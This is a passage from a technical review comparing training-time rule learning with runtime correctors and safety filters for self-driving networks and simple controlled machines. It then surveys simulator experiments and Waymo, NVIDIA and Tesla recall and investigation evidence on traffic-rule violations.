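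Toledo mentions a trade-off in combining the two methods but does not explain why the retrained TCP ran 25 stop signs. Perception errors must account for most of them, since the same network with the same properties ran only 1 stop sign when the scene graphs were perfect. The original TCP was much less sensitive to these errors, with 6 violations on perfect graphs and 10 on camera-based ones. The retrained car also got blocked less often and so met slightly more stop signs, but it covered only about 4 percent more road. It may have approached the signs at a speed or from a position that made UniAD's errors more harmful, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

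### One network for each condition

As in the tests of M4PC alone, Toledo used one randomly chosen network for each condition. The T4PC network chosen for TCP ran only 15 percent fewer stop signs than its counterpart, whereas the averages over five networks had shown reductions of 28 to 45 percent. The experiment therefore combined correction with a network that had learned unusually little from its training. A better network would have left the corrector fewer violations to prevent, though it might also have had new failures.

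Toledo ran the corrector on only one network of each kind, so the cause of the new failures is also uncertain. Two networks trained in the same way on the same recordings can still make different mistakes, so the sideways collisions may come from the property loss or from the particular network that Toledo picked. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to run the corrector on all five networks of each kind and check whether the retrained ones fail in the same new ways.

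All the drives took place in one town in clear weather. Toledo acknowledges that the results vary too much between systems to support a definitive claim, and calls for experiments that measure M4PC and T4PC together on more systems and in more environments.

### Better scores with worse perception

The car with both methods again shows that the driving score is a poor measure of compliance. InterFuser scored higher with camera-based graphs (66.5) than with graphs from the simulator's ground truth (63.2), even though it ran 16 red lights instead of 7 and hit 28 vehicles instead of 22. It got blocked on 3 drives instead of 12, because missed detections again kept M4PC from stopping the car.

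A similar trade-off explains why the corrector by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues left the average driving score unchanged in unfamiliar situations. It cut pedestrian collisions from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes and collisions with static objects from 15.0 to 7.7 percent. But timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, because the corrector can only slow the car down.

Their experiment also suggests that correcting a well-trained network may make its driving slightly worse. They staged each hazard twice on the same road, once with the kinds of objects used in training and once with unfamiliar ones. In the familiar version, the network succeeded on 93.3 percent of routes without help. The corrector lowered this slightly, to 92.3 percent, and reduced the driving score from 90.2 to 86.7.

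The corrector had few failures to prevent in those scenes, but its unnecessary interventions still slowed the car. Training that makes more situations familiar should likewise leave a corrector with fewer failures to prevent, while its unnecessary interventions would slow the car just as much. This is a reason to make correctors more precise as networks improve, but not to remove them, because a car will still meet situations that its training did not cover. However, the experiment varied the scenes and not the training, so it supports this reasoning only indirectly.

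### A later test with openpilot

Most researchers still test only one of the two methods. Ye and colleagues, for instance, train driving rules into their planner so that it needs no guidance from rules while driving. *Lao Siji* (November 2026) is a partial exception, in which Gao, Liu and colleagues tested a network at several stages of training with and without a rule-based layer that controls its speed.

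The experiments started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose network can keep to a lane and follow another car but cannot turn at junctions. The new training dealt almost entirely with steering. The network drove in simulated scenes reconstructed from recordings of real roads. When it strayed, software with access to the map supplied a path back to the route, but these corrections never included slowing down.

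The speed layer uses hand-written rules. Ten times a second, it selects the lowest of three speeds: the car's target speed, the highest safe speed for the curve ahead, and the highest speed that openpilot's own controller allows behind the vehicle in front.

Gao and colleagues tested the versions on 433 scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route. Otherwise it scores up to 1, depending on the car's progress.

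| Network | Without the speed layer | With the speed layer | Gain from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot | 0.245 | 0.377 | 0.132 |
| Trained on human driving only | 0.466 | 0.766 | 0.300 |
| Fully trained | 0.785 | 0.908 | 0.122 |

Here the two methods together clearly worked better than their separate effects would predict. The original network without the layer lost 0.755 of the possible score. The layer alone reduced this loss to 0.623, and full training alone reduced it to 0.215. The calculation used for M4PC gives an expected loss of 0.215 × 0.623 ÷ 0.755 = 0.18 with both methods, but the observed loss was 0.09.

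This is probably because training and the speed layer dealt with different failures. With the layer running, training cut the scenes in which the car left the road or its route from 132 to 16. When Gao and colleagues removed the speed limit for the vehicle in front, collisions at the front of the car rose from 15 scenes to 76, and no change to the later stages of training had much effect on these collisions. A car needs both good steering and a safe speed to finish a scene, so safe speeds help more once the car can stay on its route.

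This arrangement differs from Toledo's, where both layers used the same list of properties. It suggests that a second layer adds most when it covers what the first cannot learn. Even with both layers, 44 front collisions remained across three trained networks. Nine of the ten collisions in left turns, and many of those at stop lines, involved crossing or oncoming traffic, which a rule about the vehicle in front does not cover. The retrained InterFuser's rules had the same gap.

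The openpilot experiment provides little evidence about obeying traffic laws, because its scoring ignores traffic lights and the other vehicles replay recorded movements without reacting to the car. The speed layer is also not strictly a corrector, since it sets the speed all the time instead of only when there is a violation. Some of its benefit may have come from smoother control. Without the layer, the simulator's controller sometimes responded to impossible braking commands by steering, which made the fully trained car spin in 32 scenes. But a version of the layer that prevented most of the spins and kept the network's own speeds scored only 0.790, so most of the gain seems to come from the speed rules.

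### Interventions that nobody counted

Toledo's experiment ran M4PC on networks trained with and without the properties, so it could have tested whether M4PC changes fewer commands after T4PC training. But the published results don't show whether it did, because they count infractions and not interventions.

The number of infractions cannot replace the number of interventions. Running a stop sign counts as one infraction, but M4PC checks the car twice per second and can need several corrections in a row to prevent it. Blocked cars would distort the count much more. M4PC makes 360 checks in the 180 seconds before CARLA ends a blocked drive, and if InterFuser keeps trying to move forward while a stuck cyclist blocks the car, every check could produce an intervention. A dozen such drives could add more than 4,000 interventions, far more than all the approaches to red lights would add, and this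 would hide any effect of training.

A useful count would therefore separate moving cars from stationary ones and report interventions per kilometre, or per check in which a property was active. Recording it would take little extra work, because M4PC already determines at every check whether the command is in the permitted range. The openpilot experiment doesn't provide such a count either, because its speed layer acts at every step rather than in separate interventions. Researchers have counted interventions mainly in experiments where the corrector runs while the network learns.

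## Experiments that train a system with its corrector in place

In reinforcement learning, the network chooses its own actions during training, so a corrector can check them against the same rule in training and on the road. Researchers can then count how often the corrector intervenes under different kinds of training. Most experiments that do this, or that test what happens without the corrector, use pendulums, drones and other simple machines instead of cars.

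### Three ways to change an unsafe action

Researchers usually call the corrector a shield or a safety filter. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 studies of correctors that come with a safety proof, 18 of them about driving, and sorts the correctors by what happens to an unsafe action. Suppose the light is red, the red-light property allows commands from −1 to −0.25, and the network proposes 0.6.

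- *Replacement* discards the proposal and uses some other safe action. This can be a fixed emergency action, such as full braking at −1, or a random choice from the permitted range.
- *Projection* uses the permitted action closest to the proposal, which here is −0.25. M4PC works this way.
- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the network chooses. If the network would accelerate with 50 percent probability, hold its speed with 20, brake gently with 20 and brake hard with 10, masking removes the first two options and rescales the others to 67 and 33 percent.

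Projection leaves the machine at the edge of what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues found that few safe actions then remain at the next step, especially if the network proposes several unsafe actions in a row. Masking is easy to add when the network chooses from a short list of actions, and *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that it consistently speeds up learning. But many masks used in driving are fixed rules that ignore the car's current state.

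A car also has to satisfy several limits at once. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a driving system that creates a separate shield for each pedestrian near the car and allows only the actions that every shield permits. The design does not define what happens if no such action exists. This situation never arose in the experiments, because full braking is usually safe at low speed.

### What the network learns from a correction

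When the network outputs 0.6 and the corrector sends −0.25 instead, the car brakes and receives the reward for braking. The training software can record this event in several ways.

| Method | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the correction | 0.6 | Reward for what the car did |
| Penalise the correction | 0.6 | The same reward minus a penalty |
| Record the corrected action | −0.25 | Reward for what the car did |

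If the software hides the correction, proposals of 0.6 and −0.25 lead to the same braking and the same reward, so training does not favour the lawful command. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) restores the difference by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight times the square of the correction. For the proposal of 0.6, the correction is 0.85, the same distance that T4PC uses as its property loss, so the penalty is 0.72 with a weight of 1 and 7.2 with a weight of 10.

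*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends recording the corrected action when training the part of the system that estimates future rewards, because the system would otherwise credit results to actions it never took. In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, however, recording the corrected action helped only with projection and made learning worse with replacement. They suggest that a replacement action is often far from anything the network would have chosen, which is a problem for learning algorithms that assume the recorded actions are the network's own.

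### Intervention counts on a simulated drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone moving in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each one ten times with different random numbers. For each task, they had computed a set of states from which a safe action always exists, like the recoverable set in the theory section. The corrected machines never broke their limits, even early in training, while the uncorrected machines still broke theirs after they had stopped improving.

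On the drone, penalising corrections led to the lowest intervention rate and the highest reward, whether the corrector used replacement or projection. The reward was also higher than the average for networks trained without a corrector. This is the most direct support for the claim that training leaves less to correct, because the task and the corrector stayed the same and only the training signal changed.

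The number of interventions also depended on the corrector. When the software hid corrections, replacement intervened much less often than projection, although both used the same safe set. M4PC may likewise intervene more often than a corrector that brakes harder at the first sign of a violation.

The drone only had to stay within fixed limits, and its corrector received accurate information about its position and speed. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a real system's perception would also need to be verified. They say most research has not yet covered more complex rules, such as waiting at a red light and then moving off quickly and safely at green. They also warn that an overly cautious corrector would leave a car only trivial safe actions, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

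*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a sufficiently permissive corrector does not lower the performance the network can eventually reach with the corrector in place. The proof does not cover how the network performs without the corrector.

### Removing the corrector from a drone

A common objection to this kind of training is that the network comes to depend on its corrector. To test this, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. A perfect flight scored 250. They trained five networks with each method, then tested them from 100 starting points, both with the corrector on and with it off.

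| Corrector during training | Penalty | Score with corrector | Score without corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No | 0.1 for each step outside the limits | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Yes | Correction penalty, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Yes | Correction penalty, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Yes | Correction penalty, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Yes | Correction penalty, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

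With small penalties, the drone could hardly fly the path without its corrector. With a penalty weight of 10, the average score was the same with or without the corrector, but the scores varied far more without it, so some flights still went badly. A weight of 1 gave the best score with the corrector on, so a developer who tested only the complete system would choose a network that can hardly fly the path if the corrector fails.

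The score measures only how closely the drone followed the path. Without the corrector, every kind of network broke the flight limits, though larger penalties led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the corrector, even after training with penalties.

Adding a corrector to a network trained without one caused a different problem. The corrector repeatedly stopped the network from exceeding the limits, which made the drone fly jerkily and lowered its score from 222 to 200. Training with the corrector and a penalty weight of 1 cut measured jerkiness from 16.4 to 7.5. On a real drone, the same training raised the score from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375. But a network trained without a corrector, with a penalty for leaving the limits, reached 311.7, so most of the gain did not require running the corrector during training.

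Running the corrector during training made training much safer. The simulated drone was outside its limits in 0.22 percent of training steps, compared with 83 percent without a corrector or penalty. This matters if a machine learns in the real world, but much less if it learns in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

### Dependence on 880 trained networks

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested on a larger scale whether networks come to depend on their corrector. They trained 880 networks to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using several learning algorithms, correctors and training signals. They had tried to replicate earlier studies and found that many comparisons made the task easier for the corrected networks. When they removed those advantages, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

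In these experiments, networks sometimes became dependent on the corrector. The table shows results for one algorithm and one type of corrector, with each row averaged over ten networks.

| Task | Corrections during training | Success with corrector | Success without corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Hidden | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Penalised | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Hidden | 92% | 34% |
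| Docking in two dimensions | Penalised | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Hidden | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Penalised | 89% | 92% |

Even within a row, where networks differed only in the random numbers used for training, some became dependent and others did not. Penalties made dependence less common but did not prevent it. The docking penalty was only 0.001 for each step with an intervention, so a spacecraft corrected at all 1,000 steps of the longest possible attempt would lose 1 point, the same as for a single crash. The drone results suggest that a larger penalty might have worked better, but Hamilton and colleagues left that question for later work.

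The pendulum system probably avoided becoming dependent on its corrector because staying upright was both the task and the safety rule, so its ordinary reward already fell as the pendulum tilted. In the docking experiment, the reward favoured getting closer to the other spacecraft, while the corrector enforced a speed limit. Driving is more like docking, since a reward for progress favours going through a red light. A driving network trained with a corrector but without penalties would therefore be at particular risk of becoming dependent on it.

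When Hamilton and colleagues tested all their networks without a corrector, those trained without one and penalised for each violation were consistently among the best. If a developer can accept violations during training, letting the network make them and penalising it for each one seems a safe choice.

### Control barrier functions

Many of these correctors decide when to intervene by using a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The corrector does not wait for *h* to reach zero. It limits how fast *h* may fall:

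rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. If *h* is the gap in metres between a car and a stationary obstacle, the car may approach at no more than α × *h* metres per second. With α at 0.5, the limit is 10 metres per second at a distance of 20 metres, 5 at 10 metres and 1 at 2 metres. The car has to slow down as it gets closer, so the gap keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

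The guarantee assumes that the car can slow down as quickly as the limit falls. In this example, a car that follows the limit from 20 metres must initially brake at 5 m/s², which is possible on a dry road. If α were 1, the car could be travelling at 20 metres per second at that distance, but staying within the limit would require braking at 20 m/s², well beyond the 8 m/s² used for hard braking in earlier examples. An engineer therefore has to choose an *h* that accounts for how hard the car can brake, for instance by subtracting the stopping distance from the gap.

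Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable *h* is hard to find, particularly when obstacles move. The guarantee also needs an accurate model of how commands affect the car, with known bounds on any error. Könighofer and colleagues add that the easiest barrier functions to compute tend to be too restrictive.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used such a function to test the corrector and the penalty separately. A simulated robot had to cross a room without hitting the walls or obstacles, and each version was tested in 1,000 random rooms. One part of the penalty measured how far the robot's proposal exceeded the limit. The other, worth up to 1, measured how much the corrector changed the proposal. If the limit was 5 metres per second and the robot proposed 8, the penalty was about 4 before weighting.

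| Training | Success with corrector | Success without corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Neither corrector nor penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Corrector only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Corrector and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The network trained with only the corrector did worse on its own than the network trained without any safety measures. Its corrector had prevented the crashes it could have learned from.

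Adding the penalty fixed most of this. While the corrector was on, the penalty made almost no difference, reducing failures from 12 to 10 in 1,000 rooms. Training with the corrector also added little. With the corrector off, the network trained with both methods beat the penalty-only network by just 8 rooms in 1,000, which could be chance. The gap grew to 41 rooms when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion.

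Even the best network failed in 73 rooms without the corrector and 10 with it, so the corrector remained useful after training. The benefit of training appears when the corrector fails. If the corrector stopped working on a random 5 percent of trips, the network trained with only the corrector would fail on about 4.2 percent of all trips, and the one trained with both would fail on about 1.3 percent. When a car doesn't detect a traffic light, the effect is the same as if its corrector had stopped working.

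Yang and colleagues nevertheless wanted to remove the corrector, because a walking robot has limited computing power and noisy sensors. After training with both methods, a real humanoid robot walked around obstacles and climbed stairs without the corrector. *HULK* (2026), which describes similar training for a humanoid robot, states that the corrector's guarantee does not apply to the network once the corrector is removed.

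### Building the limit into the network

An engineer can also make the projection the last layer of the network, so that training adjusts the other layers with the corrector in place. Krasowski and colleagues describe an early example called OptLayer, which kept a robot arm from hitting obstacles. OptLayer worked only with linear models and linear limits. In a car, the last layer could take the command that the earlier layers propose and find the closest one that satisfies a control barrier function.

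During training, the gradient of the loss has to pass backwards through this layer, which can block it. Suppose the layer enforces the red-light limit of −0.25. If the earlier layers produce a command of −0.5, the constraint layer leaves it unchanged, and training works as usual. If they produce 0.6, the constraint layer changes it to −0.25, as it would for 0.59 or 0.61. A small change in the original command then has no effect on the output, so the earlier layers get no gradient to learn from. When the command includes steering as well as acceleration, training can still adjust the part that the limit leaves free.

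A network can therefore depend on its constraint layer just as it can depend on a separate corrector. One remedy is to penalise the distance between the proposal and the output. Another is to let the network choose α. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the permitted approach speed at 20 metres from 10 to 5 metres per second, so the car slows down earlier. Training can adjust α even when the proposal has no effect on the output.

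The network cannot output a command that breaks the limit, but the car's safety depends on the same assumptions as before. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that differentiable safety layers need extra assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of how the system behaves. Like a separate corrector, the layer sets no limit for a pedestrian the car's cameras miss.

### Correctors in driving simulators

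Developers of driving systems have taken into account the risk that a network will come to depend on its corrector. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) uses a corrector that replaces a dangerous lane change with slowing down, but the network can still receive a penalty for the action it proposed. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a trained network takes over from a learner when a lane change looks unsafe, and does so less often as the learner improves. The paper lists dependence on the external controller among the dangers of frequent intervention.

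*Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) uses a control barrier function to calculate the reward, so the network learns to propose safe actions itself. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tests how well this kind of learning carries over to new roads. It compares three safety rewards, one of them based on a barrier function, with ten networks trained on each. With the barrier-based reward, collisions fell quickly during the first 80 of 500 training rounds and stayed low. But when the networks drove without a corrector on a map they had not seen in training, they all had collisions. The paper concludes that learning alone does not carry safety over to new maps, and therefore adds a corrector. T4PC's networks also broke more rules in unfamiliar towns.

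Other developers add a corrector only after training. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues attached one to existing networks in a motorway simulator. The corrector brakes when the gap to the vehicle ahead is smaller than the RSS minimum. It can also speed the car up when the gap is much larger than necessary, and move it into the lane to its right when that lane is free. Because it corrects slow or untidy driving as well as dangerous driving, the number of corrections would not measure safety. Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that the corrector cannot always restore a safe state, for example when it checks the road too rarely or another vehicle moves abruptly.

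### ROAD-R: rules for labels on road scenes

Researchers can apply the same comparison to perception. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 logical rules for 22 driving videos recorded on real roads. The videos come with boxes around road users and traffic lights, and each box has labels from a list of 41, such as "car", "red traffic light" or "turn left". The rules describe what a scene can contain rather than how a car should drive. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist.

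Six existing networks for labelling video broke at least one rule in more than 90 percent of their predictions. Giunchiglia and colleagues then put the rules into the training loss, imposed them on the output, or did both.

The loss depends on how well a prediction satisfies each rule, scored from 0 to 1. One version adds up the scores in favour of the rule and caps the total at 1. For example, the rule that a traffic light cannot be both red and green is satisfied if the light is not red or not green. If the network gives "red" a score of 0.9 and "green" 0.8, then "not red" scores 0.1 and "not green" 0.2. The rule's score is their sum, 0.3, and the loss is 0.7.

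A logic solver changes the output labels until they obey all 243 rules, which takes about a thousandth of a second. The first version changed as few labels as possible. The second took into account how reliable each label usually is and how confident the network was. The table gives averages over the six networks, with accuracy on a standard scale from 0 to 100 and the loss calculated as in the example.

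| Where the rules act | Accuracy | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 29.57 | More than 90% |
| Loss only | 30.25 | No significant reduction |
| Output only, fewest changes | 29.30 | None |
| Output only, weighted changes | 29.64 | None |
| Loss and weighted output | 30.35 | None |

Training with the rules made the labels more accurate, and correcting the output made them consistent with the rules. Using both gave the best average accuracy and no violations. The accuracy gains are small and partly reflect selection, because Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best of three penalty weights and the best of nine thresholds for accepting a label. Training with the rules improved accuracy for four of the six networks, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for one.

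Building rules into training does not always reduce the need for correction. Violation counts show that the solver still had about as many predictions to repair after the network was trained with the rules. One likely reason is that the loss and the final check measure different things. For example, one rule requires every box to be labelled as at least one of ten types of road user or traffic light. If the network gives all ten a score of 0.1, the scores add up to 1 and the loss is zero. But if a label needs a score of 0.5 to count, the box has no label and the prediction breaks the rule. T4PC avoids this mismatch because its loss reaches zero exactly when the command enters the permitted range.

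Changing the fewest labels made all six networks less accurate. If a network labels a light as both red and green, removing either label counts as one change, so the solver may remove the correct one. M4PC also makes the smallest possible change. Both results satisfy the rule, but a larger or better-informed change might be safer.

A network's labels can satisfy all 243 rules and still be wrong, for example if it labels a red light only as green. If a car's corrector relied on that label, it would let the car drive through the junction.

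## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Some companies already combine a trained driving network with separate software that checks its decisions. One of them, Waymo, has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, far more than all the simulation experiments combined. But companies publish little about what happens inside the car, so most of the public evidence comes from recalls and investigations, which start after something has gone wrong.

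### What Waymo and NVIDIA publish about their designs

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that combines training with correction during driving. Large "teacher" networks learn to produce driving that is "safe, comfortable, and compliant", and smaller "student" networks that fit on the car's computer learn from them. The driving network is also trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, while a separate network called the Critic looks for poor driving. On the road, an "onboard validation layer" checks the trajectories that the driving network produces.

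Waymo combines training for compliance with a check on the planned trajectory, which is where REDriver also acts. End-to-end systems often give a corrector only a path to work with, but Waymo's network also outputs a structured description of the scene, with objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Waymo uses that description to validate driving on the road and to score it during training.

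Sharing the description has a drawback, because the part of the network that plans the trajectory also produces signals for validating it. If the validation layer depends mainly on those signals, it will tend to fail when the planner does. In its account, Waymo does not say what other information the layer uses, which rules it checks, how often it rejects a trajectory, or what the car does after a rejection. Waymo also does not say whether the layer is active while the network trains in the simulator. In the drone experiments, whether the corrector was active during training helped determine whether a network came to depend on it.

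In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, justified this kind of design by arguing that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car cannot reload and try again. The argument is sound but limited, and Waymo has a commercial interest in making it because some of its competitors rely on a single end-to-end network.

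The chip maker NVIDIA sells carmakers a system called DRIVE AV, which it introduced in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does the core driving, and a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA's product page describes this stack as safety-certified software for both perception and planning. Like M4PC, it can therefore detect a red light that the driving network has missed. How often it does so depends on how much the two stacks' errors differ, which can't be determined from a description of the architecture.

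These designs show that two large developers consider training insufficient without a check, but they don't show how well the combination works. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure is for the whole car and doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the validation layer. A car can also have few crashes and still break traffic rules, as Waymo's cars did around school buses.

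### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

An American school bus has flashing red lights and an arm with a stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers who meet a bus with these signals on must stop and stay stopped. This rule is one of the easier ones to write as a property. The precondition is that a stopped bus has its signals on, and the postcondition is that the car stands still. Unlike the rule for stop signs, it doesn't depend on what the car did before.

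Waymo's cars nevertheless broke it repeatedly. The dates below come mainly from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do |
| 22 September 2025 | First known violation: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds too early |
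| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix on all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix worked |

The cause was a conflict between two rules. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. This had caused no such trouble before the August release. But with the new prediction software, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The fix ranks staying stopped for a school bus above keeping out of another vehicle's way.

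This is a real example of two problems from the earlier sections: a wrong ranking of rules, and a change to one part of a system that causes violations in another.

The recall report is much less informative about the layers. It attributes the violations to prediction and to the decision to proceed, and does not mention the validation layer. A layer that enforced the school-bus rule should have rejected any plan to drive past. Perhaps the layer had no such rule, or its rule contained the same exception for priority vehicles, or it used the same mistaken prediction. Each explanation would require a different repair, and the report does not include enough information to determine which is correct.

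### After the school-bus fix

The earliest evidence that the fix was incomplete is weak. On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district wrote that five violations had occurred that month after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Carrier Management (2025). In one, a car passed a school bus while a student was still in the road. But Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

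The date of the 12 January violation is not in such doubt. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. It comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but does not regulate carmakers. The empty Waymo was travelling towards the bus on an undivided street, in clear weather and daylight, and was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out.

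The software relied on a human to judge whether the rule's precondition was met. The car first responded lawfully, but the human's wrong answer led it to commit a violation. In the two-layer formula, this counts toward H, the violations that the correcting layer causes, although here that layer was a person. It is unclear from the account how the car's own perception system had classified the lights, or whether the validation layer checked the plan to drive on. A second check that could detect the stop arms independently might have blocked the plan, unless the remote answer overrode it too.

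Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. Passing a stopped school bus is evidently common, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do it before deciding on the recall. Comparing the cars with human drivers helps in judging whether the cars are more dangerous than people, but it is less relevant to whether training and correction can make a car obey a rule.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

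Most of the violations NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but that does not prove the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. Only eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the end of the update, while the query opened almost a year later. If NHTSA had found 20 violations in those eight weeks and 30 in the roughly 35 school weeks since, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by two thirds, from 2.5 to about 0.9. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

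The same post quotes Waymo's reply that its cars have received no citations since March. This is weak evidence that violations fell, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and report it. The fix did not end the violations, and whether it made them rarer is unknown.

### Closed freeway lanes

Later Waymo recalls give slightly more detail about the failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

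In the NHTSA report, Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. A corrector that uses the same perception as the car will not apply the construction-zone rule if the car fails to recognise the zone. If the car recognises the zone but ranks another hazard higher, the fault is in its decision, not its perception. Waymo's wording leaves open how many of the Bay Area cars failed in each way.

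Waymo addressed both problems with a software update that improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

The incidents returned in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which involved a collision (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

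Waymo's November recall covers its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and for now the company is keeping them off freeways. This will prevent violations in closed freeway lanes, but it also means that neither retraining nor extra checks had yet given Waymo enough confidence to continue driving on freeways. The other recall filed that day concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo was still working on a remedy.

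NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a separate recall, distinguishes detection from response. On faster roads, the cars detected a flooded lane that might be impassable but only slowed down. Better perception alone would not have solved this. M4PC's gentle braking at red lights was a similar weakness.

### Tesla: the driver as corrector

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but Tesla requires the driver to watch the road at all times, and the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law. The driver therefore has to correct the system while it drives, which works only if the driver has enough time to intervene.

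In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. The reports fall mostly into these groups, and some complaints describe more than one kind of violation.

| Violation | Crash reports filed with NHTSA | Complaints | Media reports |
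|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through or failing to stop properly at a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering or turning into opposing lanes | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car came to a complete stop and then drove into the junction. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error. NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem at Joppa, but a repair for one junction shows little about how the cars behave at others.

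The investigation focuses on whether FSD's commands leave the driver enough warning and time to intervene. That depends heavily on the violation. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If a stopped car sets off at a red light, accelerating at 2 m/s², it moves about 2.3 metres in that time, and braking at 8 m/s² stops it within another metre. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 21 metres before the driver touches the brake. That may be too late for a sudden move into an oncoming lane, because a human corrector also has to act before the car leaves the recoverable set.

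Drivers can also see how FSD displays traffic signals on the car's screen, information that robotaxi records rarely reveal. Some complaints allege that FSD failed to detect and show the right colour. A wrong colour on the screen would suggest a perception error, while driving through a light correctly shown as red would suggest a decision error. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the screen may not show everything that the driving network uses. NHTSA says it will assess how well FSD detects, displays and responds to signals.

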